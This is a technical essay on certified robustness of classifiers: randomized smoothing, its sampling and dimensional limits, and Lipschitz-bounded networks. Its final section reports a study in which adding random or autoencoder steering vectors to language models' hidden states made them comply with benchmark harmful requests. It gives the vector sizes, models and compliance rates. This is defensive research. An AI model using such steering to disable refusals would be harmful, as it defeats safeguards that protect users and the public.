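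Higher resolution makes that easier. If we average each 4×4 block of a 224×224 image to get a 56×56 one, the standard deviation of independent noise falls by a factor of four. Cohen and colleagues use this to argue that larger images tolerate a larger σ and so allow a larger certified radius. But enlarging images increases the distances between them by the same factor, as it did for Shafahi and colleagues' digits, so the larger radius is no greater relative to those distances.

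### What sampling can and cannot show

No finite sample can prove that p_A is 1. If all n noisy copies get the label A, the best lower bound with confidence 1 − α is α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and 99.9 percent confidence, this bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. The procedure cannot certify a larger radius with these settings, even for a network that returns A for every input and so cannot be attacked.

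The table gives the radius that the procedure certifies with 99.9 percent confidence, in units of σ.

| Noisy copies | All votes for A | 99 percent of votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 2.21 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 2.29 |

If the vote is not nearly unanimous, most of the 100,000 copies add little. When 99 percent of votes are for A, 1,000 copies certify a radius 86 percent as large as 100,000 copies do. But even if every vote is for A, certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 copies, and 5σ takes 24 million.

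The confidence level leaves up to a 0.1 percent chance that the radius is too large, or about 50 false certificates among 50,000 images. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales up networks with a proven limit on how fast their output can change, argues that this rules out security-critical uses and that a lower error rate would take far more samples. The second claim seems overstated, because reducing the chance of error to one in a million only doubles the number of unanimous votes needed for the same radius. With 100,000 votes, the largest radius that can be certified falls only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. But sampling cannot provide a certificate with no chance of error to a user who needs one.

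### Does smoothing need exponentially many samples?

Sutton and colleagues object that methods like this one are hopeless in high dimensions. They show that noise of length r crosses a flat boundary at distance a with probability at most ½(1 − a²/r²)^(d/2), and conclude that such a method would need exponentially many samples in the dimension d to find even one change of label.

Random noise about as long as the attack almost never crosses the decision boundary. If the boundary is 1.16 away from a 224×224 color image and the noise is five times that long, the probability of crossing is below 10⁻¹³⁰⁰. But smoothing uses noise 167 times as long as the distance to the boundary, and the same formula then gives an upper bound of 3 percent. The actual probability is 1 percent, so about 1,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies land on the other side.

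The exponent in the bound is approximately −a²d/2r². If r stays fixed as the dimension grows, the probability of crossing shrinks exponentially with d. Smoothing instead fixes the noise per coordinate, so r² is about σ²d and the exponent becomes −a²/2σ². The number of samples needed still grows exponentially with (R/σ)², but not with d, so certifying a radius of 5σ takes far more samples than certifying 4σ.

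The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base network f. The base network may still misclassify points within 0.1 of x if they lie in a region so thin that noisy copies of x almost never land there. Such a region is too improbable to change the majority vote, so the certificate for g remains valid. Anyone who certifies g but deploys f alone, perhaps to save time, has no guarantee.

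The flat-boundary formula of Ford and colleagues, −σΦ⁻¹(μ), gives the same number as the two-class certificate if μ is the share of noisy copies that f gets wrong. A half-space is the extreme case in both results. With μ = 1 percent and σ = 0.5, the same noise test shows that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 1.16 of an error of the network f, but also that the vote g keeps its label everywhere within 1.16 of x.

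The objection still has some force in practice, because the long noise vectors used in smoothing reduce accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifiers labeled 67 percent of images correctly at σ = 0.25 and 44 percent at σ = 1.

### What the certificate leaves out

A certified label can be wrong. If f consistently mistakes noisy copies of a panda for a poodle, the procedure certifies "poodle", possibly with a large radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that get the correct label and a certified radius of at least r. On a new image, the user sees only the label and the radius, and can't tell from them whether the label is correct.

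The system may also fail to answer, because the certificate covers the ideal vote and the system only estimates that vote from a limited number of samples. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and the system will then often abstain.

Other kinds of changes may be harmless to a person and still lie far outside the radius. Brightening a whole 224×224 color image by a single, invisible step is a change of ℓ2 length 1.52, more than the 1.16 in the example. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel can easily be a larger change. Because small changes to many values add up, an ℓ2 certificate implies only a tiny ℓ∞ limit in large images. A radius of 1.16 covers changes of at most 0.003 to every color value, which is less than one brightness step.

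### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49 percent at radius 0.5, 37 percent at 1.0 and 12 percent at 3.0. Later systems improved on this mainly by removing noise from the noisy copies. In denoised smoothing, each noisy copy passes through a denoiser and then an ordinary classifier. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, as the denoiser.

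No single σ suits every image, because a small σ limits the certified radius and a large one lowers accuracy. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) let a second network choose σ for each image. An attacker might then alter the image to change σ, so they smooth the second network too and certify that its choice stays constant around the input. The final radius for each image is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two certifications share the permitted probability of error. On CIFAR-10, certification took 60 percent longer than with ordinary smoothing.

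The table gives their comparison on ImageNet, which used 10,000 noisy copies per image. Certified accuracy is in percent. Multiscale is an earlier method that also adapts σ to the image.

| Method | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Denoised smoothing | 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
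| Dual smoothing | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that their method beats Multiscale, and it does at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. But plain denoised smoothing with σ = 0.5 beats both adaptive methods at those radii. It scores zero at radius 2.0 because the sampling ceiling with 10,000 copies is 3.2σ, or 1.6. The comparison also leaves out smaller values of σ. Cohen and colleagues got their best result at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, so denoised smoothing can probably exceed 64.4 percent at that radius.

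Progress since 2019 has been large, mostly because base classifiers now recognize noisy images more reliably. The radii are still small for large images. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224×224 color image, changes each color value by only a third of a brightness step.

### Cheaper and tighter certificates

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card, so they certified only 500. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues calculate in *RRISE* (2026) that certifying all 50,000 images in the usual test set would take over 1,500 GPU-hours.

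*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) shows how to certify larger radii from the same samples. The two-class formula certifies nothing if p_A is below one half, but the full formula still can. For example, if A wins 45 percent of the vote and no other label has more than 10 percent, the full formula gives a radius of 0.58σ. It requires an upper bound for every rival label, though, and with 1,000 labels each bound may use only a thousandth of the permitted chance of error. Delattre and colleagues group the labels that rarely win votes, which divides the permitted chance of error among far fewer bounds. They also derive a larger radius for base classifiers whose output provably changes slowly. Both improvements keep the guarantee for each input.

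Park and colleagues avoid sampling at inference by training a surrogate network to predict, from the clean image, the share of noisy copies to which the base network would assign the winning label. They then subtract a safety margin set using held-out images. One run of the surrogate replaces up to 10,000 runs of the base network, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing's. After about 100,000 inputs, the computation saved exceeds the computation used for training.

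This replaces the guarantee for each input with one that holds on average. The margin is large enough for most images drawn from the same distribution as the held-out ones, but it may be too small for a particular image. An image that an attacker has already altered does not come from that distribution, so the guarantee does not cover a radius the surrogate computes from it.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, also accept an average guarantee, but theirs covers altered inputs. A test that takes little compute approves or rejects each input, and the method limits how often the test approves an input whose label an attacker has flipped. To keep that rate below 5 percent under attacks of length 0.14 with σ = 0.5, the simplest version caps the test's error rate on noisy but unattacked images at about 2.7 percent. This cap comes from the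 half-space argument, which gives Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) ≈ 0.027.

On ImageNet, the method certified 56 percent of images using one run of the network per image, while ordinary smoothing certified 70 percent using 1,950. Voting on the label takes another 50 runs in both cases, so the method reduces the total number of runs about 39-fold. If ordinary smoothing takes over whenever the single-run test rejects an image, the certified share rises to 72 percent, but the reduction falls to 2.4-fold. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the limit does not hold for each class separately. A class as important as stop signs could fail every time without breaching a 5 percent limit if it made up only 2 percent of inputs.

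Lin and colleagues replace the noisy runs with a calculation. They treat the network as linear near the input, work out how noise would spread its output scores, and sample from an approximation of that distribution. This made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. However, the confidence bound in step 3 now applies to votes from the approximation, so a proof about the real network also needs a bound on the approximation error. They nevertheless describe the certificates as formal guarantees. The linear approximation assumes that the noise vector is short, but in a 224×224 color image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194.

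### Models that write text

Smoothing needs a fixed set of labels to vote on, but a vision-language model, which takes an image and a text prompt, can word the same answer in countless ways. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) add a second model that sorts the answers into categories. These can be "harmful" and "harmless", the commands of a robot, or groups of answers with the same meaning. They add noise only to the image and keep the prompt fixed, so each input gets its own certificate, which covers attacks on the image only. They also find that 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies are enough with little loss of radius, which fits the small gains from extra copies when a vote is not unanimous.

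The sorting model can make mistakes. If it mislabels each of two categories at the same rate e, and puts a share q of the answers in the winning category, the true share is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). For q above one half and e below one half, this is never less than q, so using q is safe. But real errors may be more common in one direction. If 60 percent of answers are harmless, and the sorting model labels 40 percent of the harmful ones as harmless but makes no other errors, the measured harmless share is 76 percent and the radius comes out too large. The certificate would still be valid for the sorting model's labels, but not for actual harm.

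A certified "harmless" vote also means only that most of the answers are harmless, so the user may still receive a harmful one. If 90 percent of the answers to noisy images are harmless, the certificate can hold while one answer in ten is harmful. A system that relies on the certificate must therefore check that the answer it releases is in the winning category.

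## Where smoothing certificates shrink with dimension

The formula for the ℓ2 certificate from randomized smoothing does not include the input dimension d, but researchers often measure attacks on images in the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ2 radius R covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to size R/√d. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and 99 percent of the vote, the radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to 5.3/255 per color value in a 32×32 image and 0.8/255 in a 224×224 image.

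Covering the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 in the larger image would require R = 12.2, which takes σ = 5.2 with the same share of the vote. The base classifier would have to recognize images in which the noise has moved a typical color value by several times the range from black to white.

### Other kinds of noise

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms as naturally as Gaussian noise suits ℓ2. This has mostly turned out to be false for ℓp norms with p above 2. The ℓp norm raises the size of each coordinate's change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, and it approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p grows. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) consider a large class of distributions in which the noise is independent in each coordinate. They prove that, for p above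 2, the largest certifiable ℓp radius is at most of order σ/d^(1/2−1/p), which becomes σ/√d for ℓ∞.

One awkward base classifier is enough to derive a bound of this form. Suppose the noise is symmetric with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and the classifier returns the label A whenever the sum of all coordinates is below some threshold. The sum of the noise, divided by √d, is a random number Z with standard deviation σ in any dimension. Let T be the value that Z exceeds with probability 1 − p_A, where p_A is A's share of the vote. By Chebyshev's inequality, T is at most σ/√(2(1 − p_A)). An attacker who adds s to every coordinate shifts Z by s√d, and A loses its majority once this shift exceeds T. The attack has an ℓp norm of s·d^(1/p), so nobody who knows only p_A can certify an ℓp radius above

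σ / ( √(2(1 − p_A)) · d^(1/2−1/p) ).

For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the ℓ∞ limit is 16/255 for a 32×32 color image and 2.3/255 for a 224×224 one. Both limits are three times what Gaussian noise certifies, but most of the gap comes from the looseness of Chebyshev's inequality. Z is a scaled sum of d independent terms, so for any fixed noise distribution with finite variance it becomes nearly Gaussian as d grows. T then approaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and the limit for the larger image falls to about 0.8/255.

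Noise whose coordinates depend on one another does not escape either. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, ask how large the noise must be to certify an ℓ∞ radius ε for every base classifier, whenever the winning label leads by more than a share δ of the vote. They prove that the mean squared noise per coordinate must be at least

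ε²d(1 − δ) / 800δ².

The line along an attack v can be divided into pieces as long as v. If one piece contained more than a fraction δ of the noise, a classifier with a flat boundary at the end of that piece would lose more than δ of its votes when the attack shifted the noise. To prevent this, the noise must spread over at least 1/δ pieces. The ℓ∞ ball contains at least d/2 perpendicular attacks of length ε√d, and the noise must spread this widely along each one.

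Blum and colleagues conclude that using Gaussian noise and dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is almost optimal. They are right about the rate, but their lower bound on the noise is a large constant factor below what Gaussian smoothing needs. For ε = 8/255 in a 224×224 color image and δ = 0.5, the lower bound is 0.6 per color value, while Gaussian smoothing needs 18.

Heavy noise would also be harmless if a denoiser could still recover the image. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, therefore bound the certified accuracy itself. They prove that in high dimensions, smoothing cannot certify nontrivial accuracy at ℓ∞ radii above order 1/√d if the certificate uses only how often each label appears under noise. This holds for any noise distribution, even one that varies with the input. Hayes published another result on this barrier the same year.

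The assumption about label frequencies is essential. Suppose a base classifier only checks whether one color value exceeds one half, and that value is 0.9. With σ = 0.2, the winning label gets 97.7 percent of the vote and the ℓ2 radius is 0.4. No attack that changes every color value by less than 0.4, or 102/255, can alter the label. But in a 224×224 image, the certificate guarantees the label only against changes of up to 0.26/255 per color value, because the same vote share could have come from a classifier that adds up all 150,528 values.

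When p is below 2, smoothing certificates do not shrink with dimension in this way. Yang and colleagues used uniform noise to certify robustness in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy was 60 percent at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 39 percent at a radius of 4, which is enough to move four color values from black to full brightness.

### An ℓ2 limit that depends on the units

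Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, prove a limit on the ℓ2 radius that seems to contradict the dimension-free formula. It covers all continuous noise distributions that are symmetric about the origin:

R < (5/√d)·ρ.

Here ρ is the radius of a ball that holds the winning label's share of the noise, after a tiny correction to that share. In Wu and colleagues' outline of the proof, the worst-case classifier returns A only in the part of such a ball that lies on one side of a plane. Almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies within 5/√d times its radius of any plane through its center, so a short shift of the input can make A lose its majority.

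The contradiction disappears because ρ also depends on d. Gaussian noise with a fixed σ has a length of about σ√d, so the two factors of √d cancel and the limit is about 5σ in any high dimension. For a vote share of 99.9 percent in 150,528 dimensions, the limit is 5.03σ and the ordinary certificate is 3.09σ. Wu and colleagues plot their bound for σ = 1/√d, which keeps the length of the noise near 1 but makes the certified radius shrink with σ, as 1/√d.

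*Completing the Picture* therefore limits the certified radius relative to the total length of the noise. Certifying a radius of 1 in a 224×224 color image requires noise with a length of at least about 78. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) says this literature proves a tight bound on certified radii that decreases with dimension. This summary is misleading for ℓ2 with a fixed amount of noise per pixel.

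Still, it can be right to assume that σ shrinks with dimension. Suppose the base classifier returns A only inside a ball of radius 1 around the input. If σ is much above 1/√d, most noisy copies land outside the ball and A loses the vote even without an attack. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives an example of this kind in 30 dimensions, where the certified radius at the center drops to zero at σ = 0.184. In 150,528 dimensions it drops to zero at σ = 0.0026, and the radius that can be certified with 100,000 noisy copies is at most about 0.01. Whether higher dimension hurts ℓ2 smoothing therefore depends on how far the base classifier's region for the right label extends in random directions.

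### Do larger images tolerate more noise?

Cohen and colleagues' argument about averaging neighboring pixels implies that this region extends farther in larger images. If we average each 7×7 block of a 224×224 image, noise with σ = 3.5 falls to 0.5 in the resulting 32×32 image. If the base classifier then gives the right label 99 percent of the time, the ℓ2 radius for the large image is 8.1. Dividing this radius by √d gives a guarantee against changes of up to 5.3/255 in every color value, the same as for the small image. The lower bounds for ℓ∞ still hold, but σ has grown as fast as √d, which offsets their effect.

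The argument holds completely when the large image contains nothing useful beyond its coarse content, as with an enlarged digit. It fails when the label depends on fine detail, because noise with σ = 3.5 destroys that detail. It holds partly for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, some of which, such as dog breeds, are hard to tell apart in a very noisy 32×32 picture.

Measurements support a weak version of the argument. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 gave an average certified radius of 0.54 on CIFAR-10 and 0.73 on ImageNet. The radius was about a third larger on ImageNet, which has larger images, despite a hundred times as many classes. To compensate fully for the higher dimension, it would have to be seven times as large.

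That comparison uses the same σ for both datasets, and larger images might do better with more noise. Cohen and colleagues certified 12 percent of ImageNet images at radius 3.0, which covers a change of 2/255 in every color value. The matching radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.43, where Xia and colleagues' figures for ordinary smoothing imply that at least 42 percent of images are certified. This comparison is unfair to ImageNet because it has more classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training networks on the same pictures at 64×64 and 400×400, although they did not use smoothing. For the most robust networks, the shortest successful attacks were 1.6 times as long at the higher resolution for seeds and 2.6 times as long for food. They would have to be 6.25 times as long to compensate fully for the higher resolution.

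Xia and colleagues use the redundancy more directly by splitting an image's pixels into two interleaved halves, adding noise to each, and having a separate classifier vote on each half. (Their method is unrelated to Sun and colleagues', though both are called "dual randomized smoothing".) If the winning label gets the same share p of the votes on both halves, the certified radius is √2·σΦ⁻¹(p). The extra factor of √2 arises because an attack δ split equally between the halves moves each by only ‖δ‖/√2.

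With diffusion denoising, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 57.8 to 67.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 46.2 to 53.4 percent on ImageNet. At radius 2.0 on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 0 to 24.4 percent, but ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies cannot certify a radius above 1.9 for any classifier. The ImageNet baseline is also weak by current standards, since Sun and colleagues reached 64.4 percent at radius 0.5 using denoised smoothing without splitting the image.

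Xia and colleagues describe the improvement as a slower decline with dimension, from 1/√d to 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the dimensions of the halves. For equal halves, the second expression is about 2.8/√d, which declines at the same rate as 1/√d. The method gains at most a factor of √2, and only if half the pixels are nearly as informative as all of them.

### Adding a second noise distribution

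An ordinary certificate can greatly understate robustness, as in the example of the ball of radius 1. With σ = 1/(2√d), the noise has length 0.5 and all votes go to A. An attack is nearly perpendicular to the noise, so their squared lengths add, and A keeps its majority until the attack's length reaches √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87. In 150,528 dimensions, the ordinary procedure certifies a radius of only 0.005.

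*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) addresses this gap by also measuring how often the base classifier returns A under a second noise distribution, such as Gaussian noise cut off at some length. The worst-case classifier must now match both vote shares. A flat boundary close to the input would cause errors on short noise vectors as well as long ones, so a classifier that makes no errors on short vectors cannot have such a boundary. If the base classifier makes essentially no errors on noise vectors below a certain length, the certified ℓ2 radius can grow in proportion to √d, and the ℓ∞ radius then stops shrinking.

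Changing only the shape of the noise does not have this effect. In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) derive the ordinary certified radius for a family of distributions that generalizes the Gaussian. This radius converges to Cohen and colleagues' formula as the dimension d increases.

The condition on short noise is also hard to establish by sampling. Suppose a flat boundary lies 5σ from the input. One Gaussian noise vector in 3.5 million crosses it, so 100,000 copies will probably all get the label A, and shorter noise is even less likely to reveal the boundary. A classifier that is right throughout a large ball would produce the same votes. A certificate that must be valid for both classifiers with 99.9 percent confidence cannot extend far beyond 4σ, in any dimension. To certify a radius that grows with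 √d, one must therefore either know the two vote shares exactly or have a reason, independent of the samples, to believe that the base classifier has no nearby flat boundary.

### Noise that varies with the input

Several methods chose σ separately for each input and then applied the ordinary formula. This is invalid because the formula compares two Gaussians with the same σ. If the method chooses a different σ for the attacked input, the vote there uses noise that the proof does not cover. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that these certificates had no formal justification, and derive the conditions under which σ may vary.

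Those conditions tighten with dimension because the length of the noise becomes more predictable relative to its average. In a 224×224 color image, the noise has an average length of about 388σ and a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. Raising σ by 1 percent adds about 3.9σ to the average length, so almost every new noise vector is longer than almost every old one. A worst-case base classifier could return A only when the noise is shorter than some threshold. If A had 99 percent of the vote before the increase in σ, it would have less than 0.1 percent afterward, even if the attack barely moved the image. In a 32×32 color image, the same percentage increase would leave A with 94 percent.

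σ can rise by at most 0.42 percent within the certified radius if A is to keep its majority in the larger image. At that rate, σ doubles over a distance of about 164 radii. If the radius is 1.16, two images smoothed with σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 must be at least 190 apart, but two images of random static are only about 158 apart. A smoothly varying σ can therefore hardly change across a dataset of large images.

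Súkeník and colleagues also prove that varying σ never gives a larger radius than the ordinary formula for the same σ and vote share at the input. Any benefit has to come from choosing a better σ for each image. Sun and colleagues avoid the dimensional penalty by certifying that σ stays exactly constant around the input.

### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

If images vary appreciably in only k directions of the input space, we can project each image onto those directions before adding noise. Any part of an attack perpendicular to those directions then has no effect, however large it is. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi developed this idea as projected randomized smoothing in 2023. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* connects it to the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that real data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. The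 certificate remains valid even if this assumption is false, because a projection that discards useful information only makes the classifier less accurate.

According to Xia and colleagues, projected smoothing improves the lower bound on the certified volume. The gain can be enormous. For a 32×32 color image, a ball of radius 1.16 fills about 10⁻³²⁶⁸ of the cube of possible images. If the classifier used only 100 of the image's 3,072 color values and the same radius applied to those, the certified region would fill about 10⁻³³ of the cube.

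That volume makes no difference to an attacker who can move within the k directions. For the same σ and vote share, the shortest attack that the certificate fails to cover still has ℓ2 length R. The certified ℓ∞ radius depends on which directions we keep. If they are k individual color values, the radius improves from R/√d to R/√k. But the main directions of variation in photographs usually spread over the whole picture. If one of them is overall brightness, changing every value by s still moves the projected image by s√d, and the ℓ∞ radius stays at R/√d. Even a single random direction allows a movement of about 0.8s√d, so projecting onto it would raise the ℓ∞ radius for a 224×224 image only from 0.8/255 to about 1/255.

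### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A certificate can also come from the network's weights instead of random samples. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance its input moves. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of networks that keep L small by design. If L bounds the change of the whole vector of label scores in ℓ2, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·L per unit of distance. The certified radius is therefore

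(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

For L = 1 and a gap of 1.4, the radius is 0.99. Computing it takes one run of the network and no random sampling, so an unlucky sample can't make it wrong.

Every ordinary network without attention layers has some Lipschitz constant L, but the easiest upper bound on it, the product of the layers' largest stretching factors, can be far too large. If each of 30 layers can double the length of some vector, the product is about a billion, even when the whole network stretches no input that much. Designers therefore make each layer preserve lengths as closely as possible. They also train for large gaps between scores, since a small L is useless if the gaps are equally small.

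*LipNeXt* uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve ℓ2 length. Each training step multiplies a matrix by a small rotation, which keeps the matrix orthogonal up to small errors. A correction after each pass through the data removes these errors. The network mixes information between neighboring positions by shifting some of its channels sideways. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that shifting, with or without a change of sign, is the only single-channel convolution that preserves all distances when the image wraps around at its edges. These simplifications let them train networks with up to two billion weights.

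The table compares ImageNet results in percent. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks, and the denoised smoothing figures are those Sun and colleagues reported for σ = 0.5.

| Method | Runs per image | Certified radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 1 | 0.14 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| Denoised smoothing | 10,000 | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 |
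| LiResNet | 1 | 1.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 1 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| Denoised smoothing | 10,000 | 1.0 | 74.4 | 52.4 |

Smoothing certifies far more images than LipNeXt, even at a radius more than three times as large. At radius 1.0, LipNeXt also certifies a smaller share of images than the 37 percent Cohen and colleagues reached in 2019. At the small radius, it beats BRONet by only half a percentage point with more than 20 times as many weights, although BRONet was also trained on synthetic images. The gap between LipNeXt and smoothing is narrower on CIFAR-10. The best LipNeXt certified 55.8 percent of images there at radius 0.42, while Xia and colleagues report 57.8 percent at radius 0.5 for ordinary smoothing with a denoiser.

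Certified accuracy improves only slowly as Lipschitz networks get larger. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. Going from 64 to 128 layers brought no gain. Smoothing has the advantage of working with any base classifier, including large pretrained networks, whereas Lipschitz methods are harder to apply to attention because it has no simple Lipschitz bound.

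LipNeXt's certificates have no sampling error, but rounding can still make them too large. The network trains with 16-bit numbers, which can leave a matrix not quite orthogonal. If each of 32 layers stretched some vectors by 0.4 percent, L could be as large as 1.14, and a certificate that assumed L = 1 could be 14 percent too large. A strict guarantee therefore also needs a bound on the rounding errors.

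The lower bounds for smoothing do not apply to Lipschitz-bounded networks, because the Lipschitz constant L is information about the network beyond its label frequencies. But LipNeXt's certificates are in ℓ2, so its radius of 1.0 still covers only 0.66/255 per color value in a 224×224 image. Brau and colleagues' theorem also works for ℓ∞, with no factor of √d, if the network has a known and small Lipschitz constant in that norm. For the classifier that checks a single color value, the theorem gives the full radius of 0.4. Orthogonal layers do not provide such a constant, since a matrix that preserves ℓ2 lengths can increase the ℓ∞ norm by a factor of up to √d.

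## Steering a language model's hidden states

The perturbations discussed so far change a model's input. Anyone who runs a language model on their own computers can also change its hidden states, and developers sometimes do this on purpose. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and each layer computes a new hidden state for every token. Activation steering replaces a hidden state h at one layer with

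h + αv

while the model runs. The steering vector v has length 1 and sets the direction of the change, and α sets its size. Adding a vector associated with French, for example, can make a model answer in French without any retraining.

Most steering vectors come from one of two methods. Developers can run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they express positive or negative emotion, and subtract the average hidden state of one set from that of the other. They can also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Many vectors in the dictionary correspond to a recognizable topic or style.

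### Many features in one space

A feature is a text property that a model encodes, such as the text's language or whether a request is harmful. Many researchers assume that a model represents each feature as a direction in its hidden-state space, and that it has far more features than the space has dimensions. This arrangement, called superposition, relies on high-dimensional spaces having room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions.

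Suppose the hidden state is a sum of feature directions f₁, f₂, …, each of length 1 and multiplied by its strength aᵢ. A later layer can read feature j from the component of h along fⱼ, which is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ·cos(fᵢ, fⱼ),

with the sum taken over all other features. The sum is interference. If 100 other features are present with strength 1 and their directions are random, the interference in 4,096 dimensions is typically √100/64, or about 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 then usually separates a feature that is present from one that is absent. But a model with a million features would still wrongly read about 700 of them as present. If 1,000 features were present at once, the interference would be about 0.5 and the readings would be nearly useless.

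A model that computes with features in superposition must remove interference before it builds up over many layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* that the evidence for superposition is indirect and comes mainly from the success of sparse autoencoders at finding interpretable directions.

### Why a random vector should do little

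In 4,096 dimensions, a random steering vector typically has a component along any given feature's direction equal to 1/64 of the vector's length. Adding a random vector 0.75 times as long as the hidden state therefore typically changes the feature by about 1.2 percent of the state's length. To change it by 10 percent, the vector would need a cosine of at least 0.13 with the feature's direction, and the chance of that is below one in 10¹⁵.

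If refusing harmful requests depends on one such feature, adding a random vector should almost never switch it off, for the same reason that random noise rarely pushes an image across a flat decision boundary.

### A thousand random vectors

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested whether steering makes models comply with harmful requests. They used openly available models from several families, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon 3, and the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories. In the main tests they drew 1,000 random vectors, added each one to the hidden states of the prompt and the response, and recorded how often the model complied. Another language model judged the responses and counted incoherent ones as safe.

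Without steering, Llama3.1-8B complied with none of the requests. With random vectors 0.75 times as long as a typical hidden state, it complied 4.6 percent of the time. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 1 percent, so the vectors had not broadly damaged the model. People checked 100 responses that the judge had called harmful and found that six were safe. Correcting for that error rate would lower the 4.6 percent to about 4.3 percent.

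The paper's February 2026 revision gives a range of 1 to 13 percent across models. The first version, from September 2025, gave 2 to 27 percent, but the random vectors in its main tests were 1.5 or 2 times as long as the hidden state. The 27 percent figure matches the result for the worst category of requests on Llama3-8B. The average over all categories for that model was 17 percent.

Vectors from a sparse autoencoder had about the same effect on Llama3.1-8B, also 4.6 percent, even though many of them represented harmless topics such as "brand identity". Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful of these vectors with a known direction that controls whether the model refuses. The average cosine similarity was 0.027, compared with a typical absolute value of about 0.016 for a random vector, so these vectors were also almost perpendicular to the refusal direction.

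Korznikov and colleagues found that a random vector's success in causing a failure on one request predicted little about its success on another. Vectors that worked on the hardest categories were only slightly more likely to work on easier ones. Slight overlap with a single direction does not easily explain this, because the vectors with the largest overlap would then cause failures on the most firmly refused requests and on all the others as well.

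But the vectors were not all equally harmful either. If each vector had an independent 4.6 percent chance of making the model comply with any given request, about 49 percent of the vectors would have led to compliance with at least five requests. The actual share was 39 percent for random vectors and 35 percent for the autoencoder's. The most harmful vector from the autoencoder led to compliance with 35 requests, which would be practically impossible if all vectors had the same chance. Developers can therefore find some especially risky vectors by testing, but a vector that passes on one set of requests may fail on another.

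### From a small component to a large effect

The figure of 1/64 is correct for the vector's component along one feature, but the whole vector is three quarters as long as the hidden state. Adding it rotates the state by 37 degrees if the two are perpendicular, as they nearly always are.

Normalization then changes every feature, because the model rescales the hidden state to a standard length before each layer's main computations. Adding a perpendicular vector 0.75 times as long as the state makes the state √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 times as long, so rescaling shrinks every existing component to 0.8 of its previous size. For a feature that makes up more than about 5 percent of the state's length, this loss is larger than the typical change from the vector's own component along that feature. If the added vector is twice as long as the state, as in some of the earlier tests, the existing components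 shrink to 0.45 of their previous size.

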